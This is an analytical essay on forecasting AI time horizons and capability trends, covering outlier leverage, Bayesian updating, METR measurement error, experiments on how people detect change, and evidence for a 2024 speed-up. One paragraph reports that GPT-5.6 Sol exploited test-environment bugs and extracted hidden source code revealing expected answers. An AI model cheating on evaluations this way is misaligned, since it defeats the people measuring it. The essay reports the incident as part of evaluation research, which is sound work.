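The two refitted lines differ so much because of leverage, which measures how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself. For a straight line fitted to n points, the leverage of the point at time t is

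1/n + (t − average t)² / (sum of squared distances from the average)

The last of the eleven points has a leverage of 1/11 + 25/110, or 0.32, so the line moves 32% of the way towards it. The middle point, at quarter 5, has a leverage of only 0.09. The same outlier there would have left the slope unchanged and raised the forecast by just 13%.

In the four-point fit, the last point has a leverage of 0.70. It pulls the line so close that its residual falls from 2 doublings to 0.6, and someone who checked the fit for outliers might find nothing odd. The fitted doubling time falls from six months to 2.7 months, although the other three models lie exactly on the old line. A line through only the last two points gives the last point a leverage of 1 and produces a forecast about 1,000 times the old one.

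The short window can be the right choice. If growth had sped up at quarter 7, the change would have appeared in models 8, 9 and 10, and a line through all eleven points would have been slow to reflect it. But when a single model accounts for the whole change, refitting a short window means assuming a slope change on the evidence of one point.

### How much one point should change a forecaster's mind

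Bayes' rule gives a less arbitrary way to treat the outlying point. Ten points exactly on a line would imply no scatter, so suppose instead that models normally scatter around the line with a standard deviation of one doubling. About two thirds of them then land within a factor of two of the line. A forecaster compares the hypothesis that nothing has changed with the hypothesis that the level has shifted by two doublings.

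The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if there was a shift, divided by its probability if there was not. For normally distributed scatter with standard deviation σ, a residual r and a supposed shift ω, it is

LR = exp[(r·ω − ω²/2) / σ²]

With r = 2, ω = 2 and σ = 1, this is e², or about 7.4. Bayes' rule multiplies the forecaster's prior odds by this ratio. A prior of 5% for a shift means odds of 5 to 95, and

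(5/95) × 7.4 = 0.39, and 0.39 / 1.39 = 28%

A prior of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, which become 1.85, or 65%. The next model then matters as much as the surprising one did:

| Prior for a level shift | After one high point | If the next point is equally high | If the next point is on the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 74% | 5% |
| 20% | 65% | 93% | 20% |

A second point on the old line has a likelihood ratio of 1/7.4, so it cancels the effect of the first. A second point that lands halfway, one doubling above the old line, has a ratio of 1 and leaves the forecaster's odds unchanged.

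Neither prior is unreasonable. With one model a quarter, a 5% chance that any given model starts a shift implies about one shift every five years, and 20% implies one every fifteen months. AI has too short a history to show which is closer. Two forecasters who both apply Bayes' rule correctly can therefore look at one high point and conclude, respectively, that there was probably no shift and that there probably was. (People also make systematic errors when they judge whether something has changed, which the next section discusses.)

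Their forecasts differ less than this suggests. If each takes a probability-weighted average of the two hypotheses on a logarithmic scale, the first expects a horizon of about 24 hours a year later and the second about 39. These forecasts differ by a factor of 1.7, while those from discarding the point and from refitting the last four points differ by a factor of 14.

Scatter matters more than the prior here. If the standard deviation were half a doubling, the likelihood ratio would be about 3,000, and even the sceptic with a 5% prior would be 99% sure of a shift. If it were one and a half doublings, the ratio would be 2.4 and the sceptic would be only 11% sure. People who argue about whether a model was a breakthrough may be disagreeing about how noisy the test is.

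The ratio of 7.4 is also the highest this result can give, because it assumes a shift of exactly the size observed. Anyone who picks the size after seeing the result can get this maximum. A forecaster who had expected a shift of one doubling would get a ratio of 4.5, and one who had expected four doublings would get 1.

The calculation also leaves out isolated jumps. Suppose a forecaster initially assigns a 5% probability to a level shift of two doublings, 10% to a one-off result of the same size, whether an error or a real jump, and 85% to ordinary scatter. After the high point, these probabilities become 19%, 38% and 43%. The one-off result is still twice as likely as the level shift because the high point supports both equally. Only results from later models, or evidence from outside the series, can change that ratio.

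Outside evidence is often a causal explanation. The LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that horizons grew faster for a while because developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. The extra growth would stop once reinforcement learning used as much computing power as the earlier stage of training, leaving horizons less than a year ahead of the old trend. In the eleven-model example, a level shift of two doublings puts the trend exactly one year ahead.

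*metr time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, likewise predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. In both forecasts, the slope changes temporarily and leaves a level shift behind. Someone who finds this mechanism plausible has reason to give level shifts a higher prior and permanent slope changes a lower one, and no single point on the chart can show they are wrong.

### Where errors in time horizons come from

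A standard deviation of one doubling is roughly right for the most capable models METR had measured as of early 2026. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is 3.7 doublings wide. If it covers 95% of a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is about 0.95 doublings. The same calculation gives about 0.54 for Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval in the January table was much narrower. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

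*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published by METR in March 2026, examines where this uncertainty comes from. It focuses on Opus 4.6, the top performer at the time. That model's estimate depended most on the assumptions because few tasks were hard enough to show its limits.

The choice of tasks is the largest source of error in METR's horizon estimates. The suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with the shortest taking a human one second and the longest taking between 20 and 30 hours. If the few tasks of a given length happen to suit a model, its estimated horizon rises. The choice of tasks often moves an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. METR's published intervals include this error but not the error from other sources.

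An outlying result can also come from the curve that METR fits to each model's successes and failures. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so fitting such a failure makes the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

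When METR also tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizon for recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to. By METR's figures, that curve puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its human testers fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths its researchers had to guess fall within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of tasks have no valid human measurement. Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too long, so a model that solves them gets too much credit.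 METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

Developers can also see about 15% of the suite, because those tasks are public. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' estimates change by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine learning problems. On two of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% and 25% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate because the model seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems. If METR is right, part of the high estimate reflects a real strength on one kind of task, which a different suite might barely have measured.

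When METR left out the public tasks and corrected for noisy human times, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is 1.2 doublings below the published figure but still inside the published interval. A forecaster who saw the model as one doubling above the trend could therefore explain the whole gap by analysis choices that METR considers reasonable.

Cheating can cause even larger errors. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR counts these attempts, a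 difference of 4.6 doublings. METR considers none of the values reliable.

A model can also be an outlier on the chart even if its ability is in line with the trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. A small improvement in ability can therefore move a model across much of this range, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger one. Their alternative curves, which allow for this flat stretch, predicted success on unseen tasks better than the shared-steepness logistic on all 12 of their measures. Outside the flat stretch, the relationship between task length and difficulty is roughly straight, but they see no reason to expect that to continue for longer tasks. A jump on METR's newer, longer tasks could therefore partly reflect another flat stretch.

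### When errors persist from one model to the next

Several of these measurement errors would also affect the next model, because METR would test it on the same tasks and use the same human times and type of curve. For example, the fitting procedure that METR corrected in March had penalised steep curves, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. This made the whole trend slightly too steep, so the error looked much more like fast growth than like an outlier.

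Most of the changes that METR examined in March also lower recent 50% horizons, and its correction for noisy human times had little effect on the estimates for models before Opus 4.5. If that correction is right, the most recent estimates are too high and growth has been slower than the chart suggests.

Other work points to a steadier growth rate. LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting human testers' failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowered them. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. However, the analysis did not test whether METR's stronger testers took on the harder tasks. If they did,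 the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and the doubling time could be wrong.

Shared errors weaken the evidence from a second high point. The rise from 5% to 74% depends on the errors in the two measurements being independent. If half of the error variance is common to both models, the combined likelihood ratio falls from about 55 to about 14, and the forecaster with a 5% prior reaches only 43%. A second high result would be stronger evidence if it came from a test other than METR's. But shared errors partly cancel when two models are compared on the same tasks, so the gap between the models can be more certain than either one's interval suggests.

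### Whether to down-weight outliers

Least squares gives large residuals a lot of influence because it squares them. Robust methods limit this influence. One of the simplest, the Theil–Sen estimator, draws a line through every pair of points and takes the median of the slopes. Of the 55 pairs in the worked example, 45 join two of the first ten models and have a slope of 0.5, while the ten that include the last model are steeper. The median slope is therefore 0.5, and the one-year forecast stays at 16 hours however high the last point is.

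Forecasters have good reason to be cautious about a single outlying result. METR has had to correct its estimates once already, and its result for GPT-5.6 Sol could have moved a fitted trend a long way up or down, depending on one scoring decision. A forecaster who uses a robust method does not have to decide which measurements to trust, and so is less able to discard results they dislike.

The drawback of the median slope is that it responds late to a real change. If the eleventh model marked a real level shift and every later model was equally far above the old line, the median slope would not move until the sixth high model, fifteen months after the first. If the growth rate had changed instead, the median would start to move with the fourth high model. A company that needs a year to tighten its security cannot wait for the median to move before it starts.

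This drawback is especially serious for frontier models. Robust methods work best when bad points are scattered among many good ones, which outweigh them. A breakthrough first appears as a single high point at the end of the series, with no later results to confirm it, so a robust method discounts it.

Frontier series also consist mainly of record-setters, and a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement came out too high. Suppose four companies release equally good models in the same quarter and each measurement has an independent error of one doubling. The highest of the four will be too high by about one doubling on average. This bias should be smaller in METR's series, because its models are tested on many of the same tasks. But any upward bias affects most of the points, so taking a median does not remove it. If more companies compete for the record each year, the bias grows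 and makes the trend look steeper.

A better compromise is to weight each point by how precisely it was measured instead of by how surprising it is. Based on their intervals, Opus 4.6's measurement would get about a third of the weight of Opus 4.5's. In the worked example, giving the last point a third of the weight of the others lowers the one-year forecast from 32 hours to about 21. This still somewhat penalises an exceptional model, because solving nearly every task widens a model's interval. But the lower weight doesn't depend on what the forecaster expected to see.

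Forecasters who prefer to wait for the next model may not see it on the chart. If the 16-hour result was a real but isolated jump, the next three models on the old trend line would have horizons of about 6, 8 and 11 hours, and no model on that line would match the record for a full year. METR might not include these models. When it moved to its new suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some had been far from the frontier when they were released. It also warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models. If METR skipped the ordinary models, readers would see one very high result followed by a gap, and they would miss the results that should bring a forecaster with a 5% prior back to 5% and below.

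## How people judge whether a process has changed

When a surprising model comes out, most forecasters judge whether something has changed by intuition rather than by working through Bayes' rule. They can see a change that hasn't happened or miss one that has. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give a business example of each error. In the late 1980s, Xerox took Japanese chipmakers' interest in an X-ray manufacturing method as a sign of a fundamental shift in the industry and moved significant resources into it, but the shift never came. A decade earlier, managers at the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, and the company lost its dominance of the American market. Such errors are easy to identify in hindsight, so Massey and Wu designed an experiment in which they could calculate the right answer at every step.

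### Red balls and blue balls

In each round, a computer drew ten balls, one at a time, from one of two urns. The red urn held mostly red balls and the blue urn held mostly blue ones, in mirrored proportions. For example, if 60% of the balls in the red urn were red, 60% of those in the blue urn were blue. The computer started with the red urn. Before each draw, it had a fixed probability of switching to the blue urn, and it never switched back. Participants saw the balls but not the urn, and after each ball they stated the probability that the computer had switched.

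Massey and Wu recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago, who played 18 rounds each. The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and the urns were split 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10. Participants could see both the chance and the split throughout the round. They could earn or lose up to 10 cents per answer under a rule based on squared error. After each round, they learned whether and when the switch had happened.

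Let p be the probability, before the new ball, that the computer has already switched. Let q be the chance of a switch before each draw, and let d be how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one, which is 1.5 for the 60:40 urns and 9 for the 90:10 urns. After a blue ball, the odds of a switch are

odds = d × [p + q(1 − p)] / [(1 − q)(1 − p)]

After a red ball, one divides by d instead of multiplying. Suppose the first two balls are blue. With 60:40 urns and a 5% chance of switching, the probability of a switch is 17%. With 90:10 urns and a 20% chance of switching, it is 96%. (*Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) uses the same example but gives 92% for the second case, which is the answer for a 10% chance of switching.) Someone who answers 60% in both cases overreacts in the first, where the balls are weak evidence, and underreacts in the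 second, where they are strong evidence.

### Reacting to the signal and neglecting the system

Massey and Wu expected people to make roughly this mistake. Their "system neglect" hypothesis is that people respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. Here the signals are the balls drawn, and the system is the mix of balls in each urn and the chance of a switch.

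The idea builds on a 1992 paper by Griffin and Tversky about how people weigh evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and we want to know which side. People find four heads in five tosses more convincing than 32 heads in 60. But the odds that the coin favours heads depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is three in the short run and four in the long one. This makes the odds about 13 to 1 after the short run and 30 to 1 after the long one.

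In the urn experiment, Massey and Wu fitted a version of the Bayesian formula in which people can misweigh q and d. Their estimates imply that participants treated a 2% chance of switching as if it were 3.4% and a 20% chance as if it were 10%. Participants also responded to a blue ball from the 60:40 urns as if d were 2.1 instead of 1.5, and to one from the 90:10 urns as if d were 5.6 instead of 9.

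In the first experiment, participants raised their estimates too little after a blue ball in 11 of the 12 settings. For this experiment, it is therefore a little too strong to say, as summaries of this work usually do, that people overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare, and underreact when signals are precise and change is common. The hypothesis predicts only where people will react more or less relative to the correct answer. In the noisiest and most stable setting, estimates typically rose by 2.2 percentage points when they should have risen by 5.6. In the most precise and unstable setting, they rose by 11.6 points instead of 23.1. The shortfall in points is larger in the unstable setting, as the hypothesis predicts, but it is a smaller share of the correct movement.

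The other two experiments give better evidence of real overreaction. In one, Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls so that the correct final answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. For example, the correct answer is 41% for three red balls followed by three blue ones from 60:40 urns with a 5% chance of switching. It is also 41% for red, red, blue, red, blue, red from 80:20 urns with a 15% chance, although the first sequence looks much more like a switch. People tended to answer too high in noisy, stable settings and too low in precise, unstable ones, and 29 of the 32 participants mostly followed the predicted pattern. Careless errors can't easily explain this, because the correct answers were as far from 0% and 100% in one setting as in another.

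In the last experiment, 50 students guessed the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents per correct guess. The best strategy is to guess blue as soon as the blue urn is the more likely source. In the most stable and noisy setting, students first guessed blue when the probability that the blue urn was the source averaged 11%. In the most unstable and precise setting, they waited until it averaged 90%. The 11% is weaker evidence of overreaction than it appears, because the probability usually stayed low in that setting, so any stray guess of blue would count as an overreaction. The 90% is stronger evidence of underreaction. A single blue ball in that setting already makes the blue urn about 75% likely for the next draw, so many students seem to have waited for a second.

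### Practice, and a rival explanation

These participants faced new urns in every round, so they had little chance to get used to any of them. Li and colleagues therefore kept each of 240 people in one setting for 20 rounds. Average earnings rose from 84.2% to 86.6% of what a perfect Bayesian would have earned. Most of the learning took place where signals were precise. System neglect shrank but did not disappear. People learned least where a red ball often followed the first blue one, which made the blue ball look like a false alarm. How often this happened accounted for 40% of the variation in learning, though that figure is based on only 12 settings.

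More recently, Wang, Wu and Wu, in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, gave the urn task to 30 people in a brain scanner. Participants behaved as if switching chances of 1%, 5% and 10% were about 3.7%, 5.2% and 6.9%. One reviewer, whose comments the journal eLife published with the article, argued that many other models could fit these data. People might be pulling each number towards the experiment's average of about 5%. Others might ignore the stated numbers or shade their answers towards 50%. The reviewer suggested that an experiment with a different average could distinguish the averaging explanation from system neglect.

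Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had addressed such explanations in 2005 by looking at median answers and matching the correct probabilities across settings. This is a good reply to the suggestion that people move their answers towards 50%, but it doesn't rule out averaging. Someone who assumes a 5% chance of switching in every setting will give estimates that are too high in stable settings and too low in unstable ones, even when the correct answers match.

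The learning experiment is a better test because each participant saw only one setting and had no others to average it with. System neglect still appeared, but less strongly than in the 2005 study. People who saw only the 60:40 urns gave balls drawn from them almost exactly the right weight from the start, while the 2005 participants, who saw all three kinds of urn, gave them far too much. Averaging therefore probably explains only part of the original result.

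If experts pay too little attention to the system, they will misjudge a surprise even if someone tells them how noisy the test is. If they instead fall back on an average, they are using their experience, which is sensible when nobody can tell them the true rate of change.

### Forecasting a series whose level moves

Forecasters usually have to predict a number instead of saying whether an urn has changed. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, studied this using artificial series with two kinds of random shock. Temporary shocks affected one period only, while lasting shocks moved the level of the series for good. The best forecasting rule for such a series is exponential smoothing, which corrects each forecast by a fraction α of the latest error:

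new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest value − old forecast)

If c is the size of the lasting shocks and n the size of the temporary ones, the best fraction is

α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n²

With no lasting shocks, α is 0 and the forecaster should ignore every surprise. With lasting shocks four times as large as the temporary ones, W is 16 and α is 0.94. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, describe repetitions of these two conditions with 274 students at two universities:

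| Series | Best weight on the latest error | Original experiment | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large lasting shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Students in all three groups overreacted to noise in the stable series and underreacted in the unstable one. Kremer and his co-authors found that these mistakes reduced accuracy more when the series was stable.

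O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993) had people forecast ten series with major breaks, covering five kinds of discontinuity and two levels of noise. People did significantly worse than simple models, both around the break and in the stable stretch after it, although many researchers had expected human judgment to beat statistical models when circumstances changed dramatically. Participants also changed their forecasts in response to random fluctuations, especially in the noisier series. According to Feddersen, the participants were MBA and PhD students, and they detected changes of level more slowly than exponential smoothing did.

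A single habit could explain why the same people reacted too slowly to real changes and too strongly to random ones. If the level jumps, a forecaster who always corrects 40% of the latest error will have covered 40% of the distance to the new level after one period and 78% after three, while someone who corrects 90% will have covered 90% after one. But when the level hasn't changed, the first forecaster still moves 40% of the way toward each random fluctuation.

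The students had little information besides the numbers, whereas an AI forecaster may know why a score jumped. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a statistical model that predicts who will go to the cinema. If we know that someone has just broken a leg, we should overrule the model. News that a developer has changed its training method might be this kind of knowledge, but much of what circulates before a release is rumour. Feddersen reviews experiments on rumours, which had mixed results. In one, business students quickly recognised false information about where a series was heading. In another, participants kept acting on rumours that gave only the direction of a change and were right just 62.5% of the time.

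### What this predicts for AI forecasters

No published experiment appears to have tested AI forecasters for system neglect, so applying it to them is an inference. The hypothesis predicts that forecasters will overreact to a surprising model when frontier scores are noisy and real breaks are rare, and underreact when breaks are common and several benchmarks agree.

In the previous section's example, a model two doublings above the trend had a 65% chance of marking a level shift if results scattered by one doubling and one model in five started a shift. The chance would be only 8% if results scattered by two doublings and one model in twenty started a shift. A forecaster who says 40% in both cases would underestimate the chance of a shift in the first and greatly overestimate it in the second.

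Telling which case holds requires knowing how noisy the tests are, how much of their error is shared, and how often breaks occur. Evaluators can learn about the noise by testing the same models on different sets of tasks. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks if, for instance, a developer trained the model on material that resembles all of them.

How clearly a result signals a change also depends on the kind of change. If the doubling time falls from six months to four, a model released three months later will be only a quarter of a doubling above the old trend. If results scatter around the trend by one doubling, that result multiplies the odds of a change by just 1.03. A test precise enough to reveal a large jump can therefore still give very noisy signals about a change in slope.

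The rate of breaks is the hardest of these to estimate. AI has a short record, and the number of breaks in it depends on how large and lasting a change must be to count as one. Massey and Wu could identify overreactions because they had told participants the exact chance of switching. As they acknowledge, decision makers outside the laboratory seldom know such numbers. An AI forecaster who gives a 65% chance of a break may be overreacting, or may believe that breaks are common and have calculated correctly.

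When the rate of level shifts is unknown, a surprising result is also evidence about that rate. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that one model in twenty or one model in five starts a level shift. After a result that is 7.4 times as likely if there was a shift, the forecaster should give the higher rate a probability of 63%. The expected chance that the next model starts another shift then rises from 12.5% to 14.5%. A participant in the urn experiment would have been wrong to revise the chance of switching in this way, because the screen showed the true chance.

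AI forecasters also have much less opportunity to learn than Li and colleagues' participants, who each saw 200 balls and were told after every round when the switch had happened. If one frontier model came out each quarter, forecasters would need fifty years to see 200 results, and nobody would tell them when the breaks had happened. To judge whether forecasters have overreacted to a surprising model, an organiser would at least need to have asked them beforehand how often they expect breaks and how noisy they think the test is.

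## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

Many forecasters now treat 2024 as the year when AI progress changed pace. The idea goes back to METR's first paper on time horizons, from March 2025, where the researchers mentioned that growth might have been faster in 2024 than the long-run doubling every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a revised version of that paper, added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes. That was further above the long-run trend than chance would usually produce (p = 0.006). The doubling time was 207 days for the whole series and 143 days for models from 2024, but the researchers had low confidence in the recent trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

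A single line also seemed to fit very well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR reported an R² of 0.98, which means that the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But the high R² is weak evidence against a late speedup, because horizons had grown from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, almost twelve doublings, and a bend that adds one doubling at the end barely lowers the R² of such a long series.

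Some writers soon dropped the caution. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's capability index, the ECI, cites METR for a "potential" acceleration from seven months to four. In March 2026, *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cited the same METR paper for "a recent acceleration to approximately four months", without "potential", although 143 days is closer to five months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), from July, still refers to a "possible acceleration in 2024". New evidence had arrived in the meantime, so a more confident description was partly justified.

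### Two lines instead of one

Much of that evidence came from Epoch AI. The Rosetta Stone paper had already found a break in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the researchers' threshold for an acceleration, a factor of two.

Epoch AI looked at the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and tried 5,000 possible dates for that point. The date that left the smallest squared residuals was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after. Epoch also reports a 40% speed-up in METR's series, dated to October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

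Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used scores that penalise extra parameters. One of them is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which is higher when the model fits better. Lower scores are better. With 17 points, each parameter adds ln(17), or about 2.8, to the score. The bent line has two more parameters than the straight one, a second slope and the date of the bend, but it still scored lower, at 47.0 compared with 50.4. If someone had thought the two models equally likely beforehand, this difference would make the bend between five and six times as likely as the straight line. Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples from the frontier data, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them.

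This is moderate support, and it may be a little weaker than the score suggests. BIC counts the date as one ordinary parameter, but trying 5,000 dates gives many chances to find a bend that fits the noise. Counting the search as one extra parameter raises the bent line's score to 49.8, which still barely wins, while counting it as two raises the score to 52.7, and the straight line wins.

There is also little early data. In Epoch's list of scores, only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the breakpoint, four of them within about three months around the start of 2022. The earlier slope therefore depends heavily on the two later models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Epoch's 90% interval for the original GPT-4 ran from 115 to 133, about as wide as the total rise in scores before the breakpoint.

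### Epoch's test on unseen data

A stricter test is whether a bend in the curve helps predict results not yet used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports such a test on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine learning code.

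Epoch compared eight curves for each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two if BIC prefers a break | At most one change of pace |
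| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Progress that speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Progress that speeds up at a steady rate |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Progress that keeps speeding up |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Progress that speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

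Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series and used it to predict the later part. For the ECI, the first round used only models released up to June 2024. Epoch then added the next model, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this until it ran out of data. It scored each curve by the square root of its average squared error. Before running the comparison, Epoch chose predictions up to six months ahead as its main measure, because shorter predictions hardly test a forecast and longer ones leave too few results to score.

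More frequent releases can make progress look faster when it isn't, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. Two of them used daily values, so that months with many releases didn't count for more than months with few. To test how robust the winning curve's lead was, Epoch reran the comparison after dropping single models or blocks of 10% of the days. It counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal significance test.

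Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the reasoning split did best. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast, so the split contains both a level shift and a slope change. But several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine the growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence that it did so suddenly rather than gradually.

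The test also provides less independent evidence than the number of rounds suggests, because the six-month windows overlap and all the unseen results come from the same two years or so. The winning curve's success shows that the split describes this period well, but a forecaster in June 2024 could not have used the split, because there were no reasoning models yet.

### When the trend bent

An independent analyst on the forum LessWrong ran a simpler test on METR's record-setting models. The analyst used BIC to compare one line with two and found that two fitted better. To check whether a few models were responsible, the analyst repeated the comparison several thousand times, each time removing a random 20% of the points, and concluded that two lines still fitted better.

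A commenter who had worked with this kind of regression warned that the date of the bend would probably be unstable. The analyst checked and found that the 5th percentile of the dates was the start of 2023, the median was late April 2024, and the 95th percentile was early May 2024. Epoch's 90% interval for the break in the ECI is similar, from March 2023 to August 2024.

It may seem odd that we can be fairly sure of a bend without knowing when it happened. The evidence for a change of slope comes from every point on both sides, because the points far from the bend show how steep each line is. The evidence for the date comes mostly from the few points near it. With Epoch's two slopes, moving the bend by three months while keeping the rest of the fit fixed shifts the later line by only 1.8 ECI points:

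(15.5 − 8.3) × 0.25 = 1.8

Epoch's interval for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a typical model from around that time, is ten points wide. Also, no model beat GPT-4's ECI score between March 2023 and February 2024, so there is little data to fit if the change happened in that period.

The choice of data matters too. Epoch dates the speed-up in METR's horizons to October 2024, several months after the latest date in the LessWrong analyst's range, even though both used METR's results. Korenblit, a data science student who refitted the series allowing for errors in the human times, puts the bend in early 2024. In that fit, the slope after the bend is more than seven times the slope before it, compared with 1.4 times in Epoch's. When combined with a straight line, the bent line received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

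### Whether reasoning models caused it

The LessWrong analyst thought reasoning was the most likely cause but was puzzled that the bend seemed to come months before o1-preview. The method may partly explain this. It fits two connected lines, so it cannot show a sudden jump. If capability jumps in September, the steeper second line has to begin before then to reach the higher level in time.

Epoch's later figures show how large this effect could be. Epoch AI repeated the reasoning split with data from 1 September 2026 and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. More precisely, the slopes are 14.2 and 6.4, so if we extend both lines backwards, they meet

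4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years

earlier, in early February 2024. A connected fit could therefore put the bend in the first half of 2024 even if nothing special happened then.

However, Epoch's scores also suggest that progress sped up among models that don't reason before answering. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then by 11 points to 137.6 in February 2025. The March 2023 score is for the original GPT-4 and is noisy. If it is too high, progress in 2023 was faster than these figures suggest. But the 11-point gain over the following year is still close to the pace of the reasoning models, and reasoning can't explain it.

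Reinforcement learning could have contributed to both. Developers can use it to improve models that answer directly as well as models that reason, and they are not always open about how much they use. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split is not clean, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering, and reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. A chart of scores against dates can't separate the effects of changes that came so close together. That would require training otherwise similar models with and without each change.

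### What the metrics leave out

WeirdML V2 was the only one of Epoch's four measures that showed no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress there did not speed up because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

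If that is right, the acceleration may be narrower than the other three measures imply. They concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can therefore train on large numbers of problems. WeirdML also tests programming, so progress might not have sped up even in all kinds of programming. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, and could easily have missed a real change of slope with so short a baseline. The WeirdML result is a good reason to test more widely, but weak evidence that progress outside the usual benchmarks stayed at its old pace.

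The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* takes this objection further, arguing that METR's tasks measure exactly what the laboratories are working on, and that a developer could raise its horizon by collecting training problems in machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more could raise the estimate noticeably.

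This is a strong objection to reading the faster trend as a change in AI's general ability. It is a weaker objection to using the trend to forecast METR's horizons or the ECI, since developers will presumably keep training for these skills. Developers were already training models to write code in 2023, so the objection explains an acceleration only if their effort on benchmark-like tasks grew faster after 2024 or began to produce larger gains. That may well have happened, and if so, progress on those tasks did speed up.

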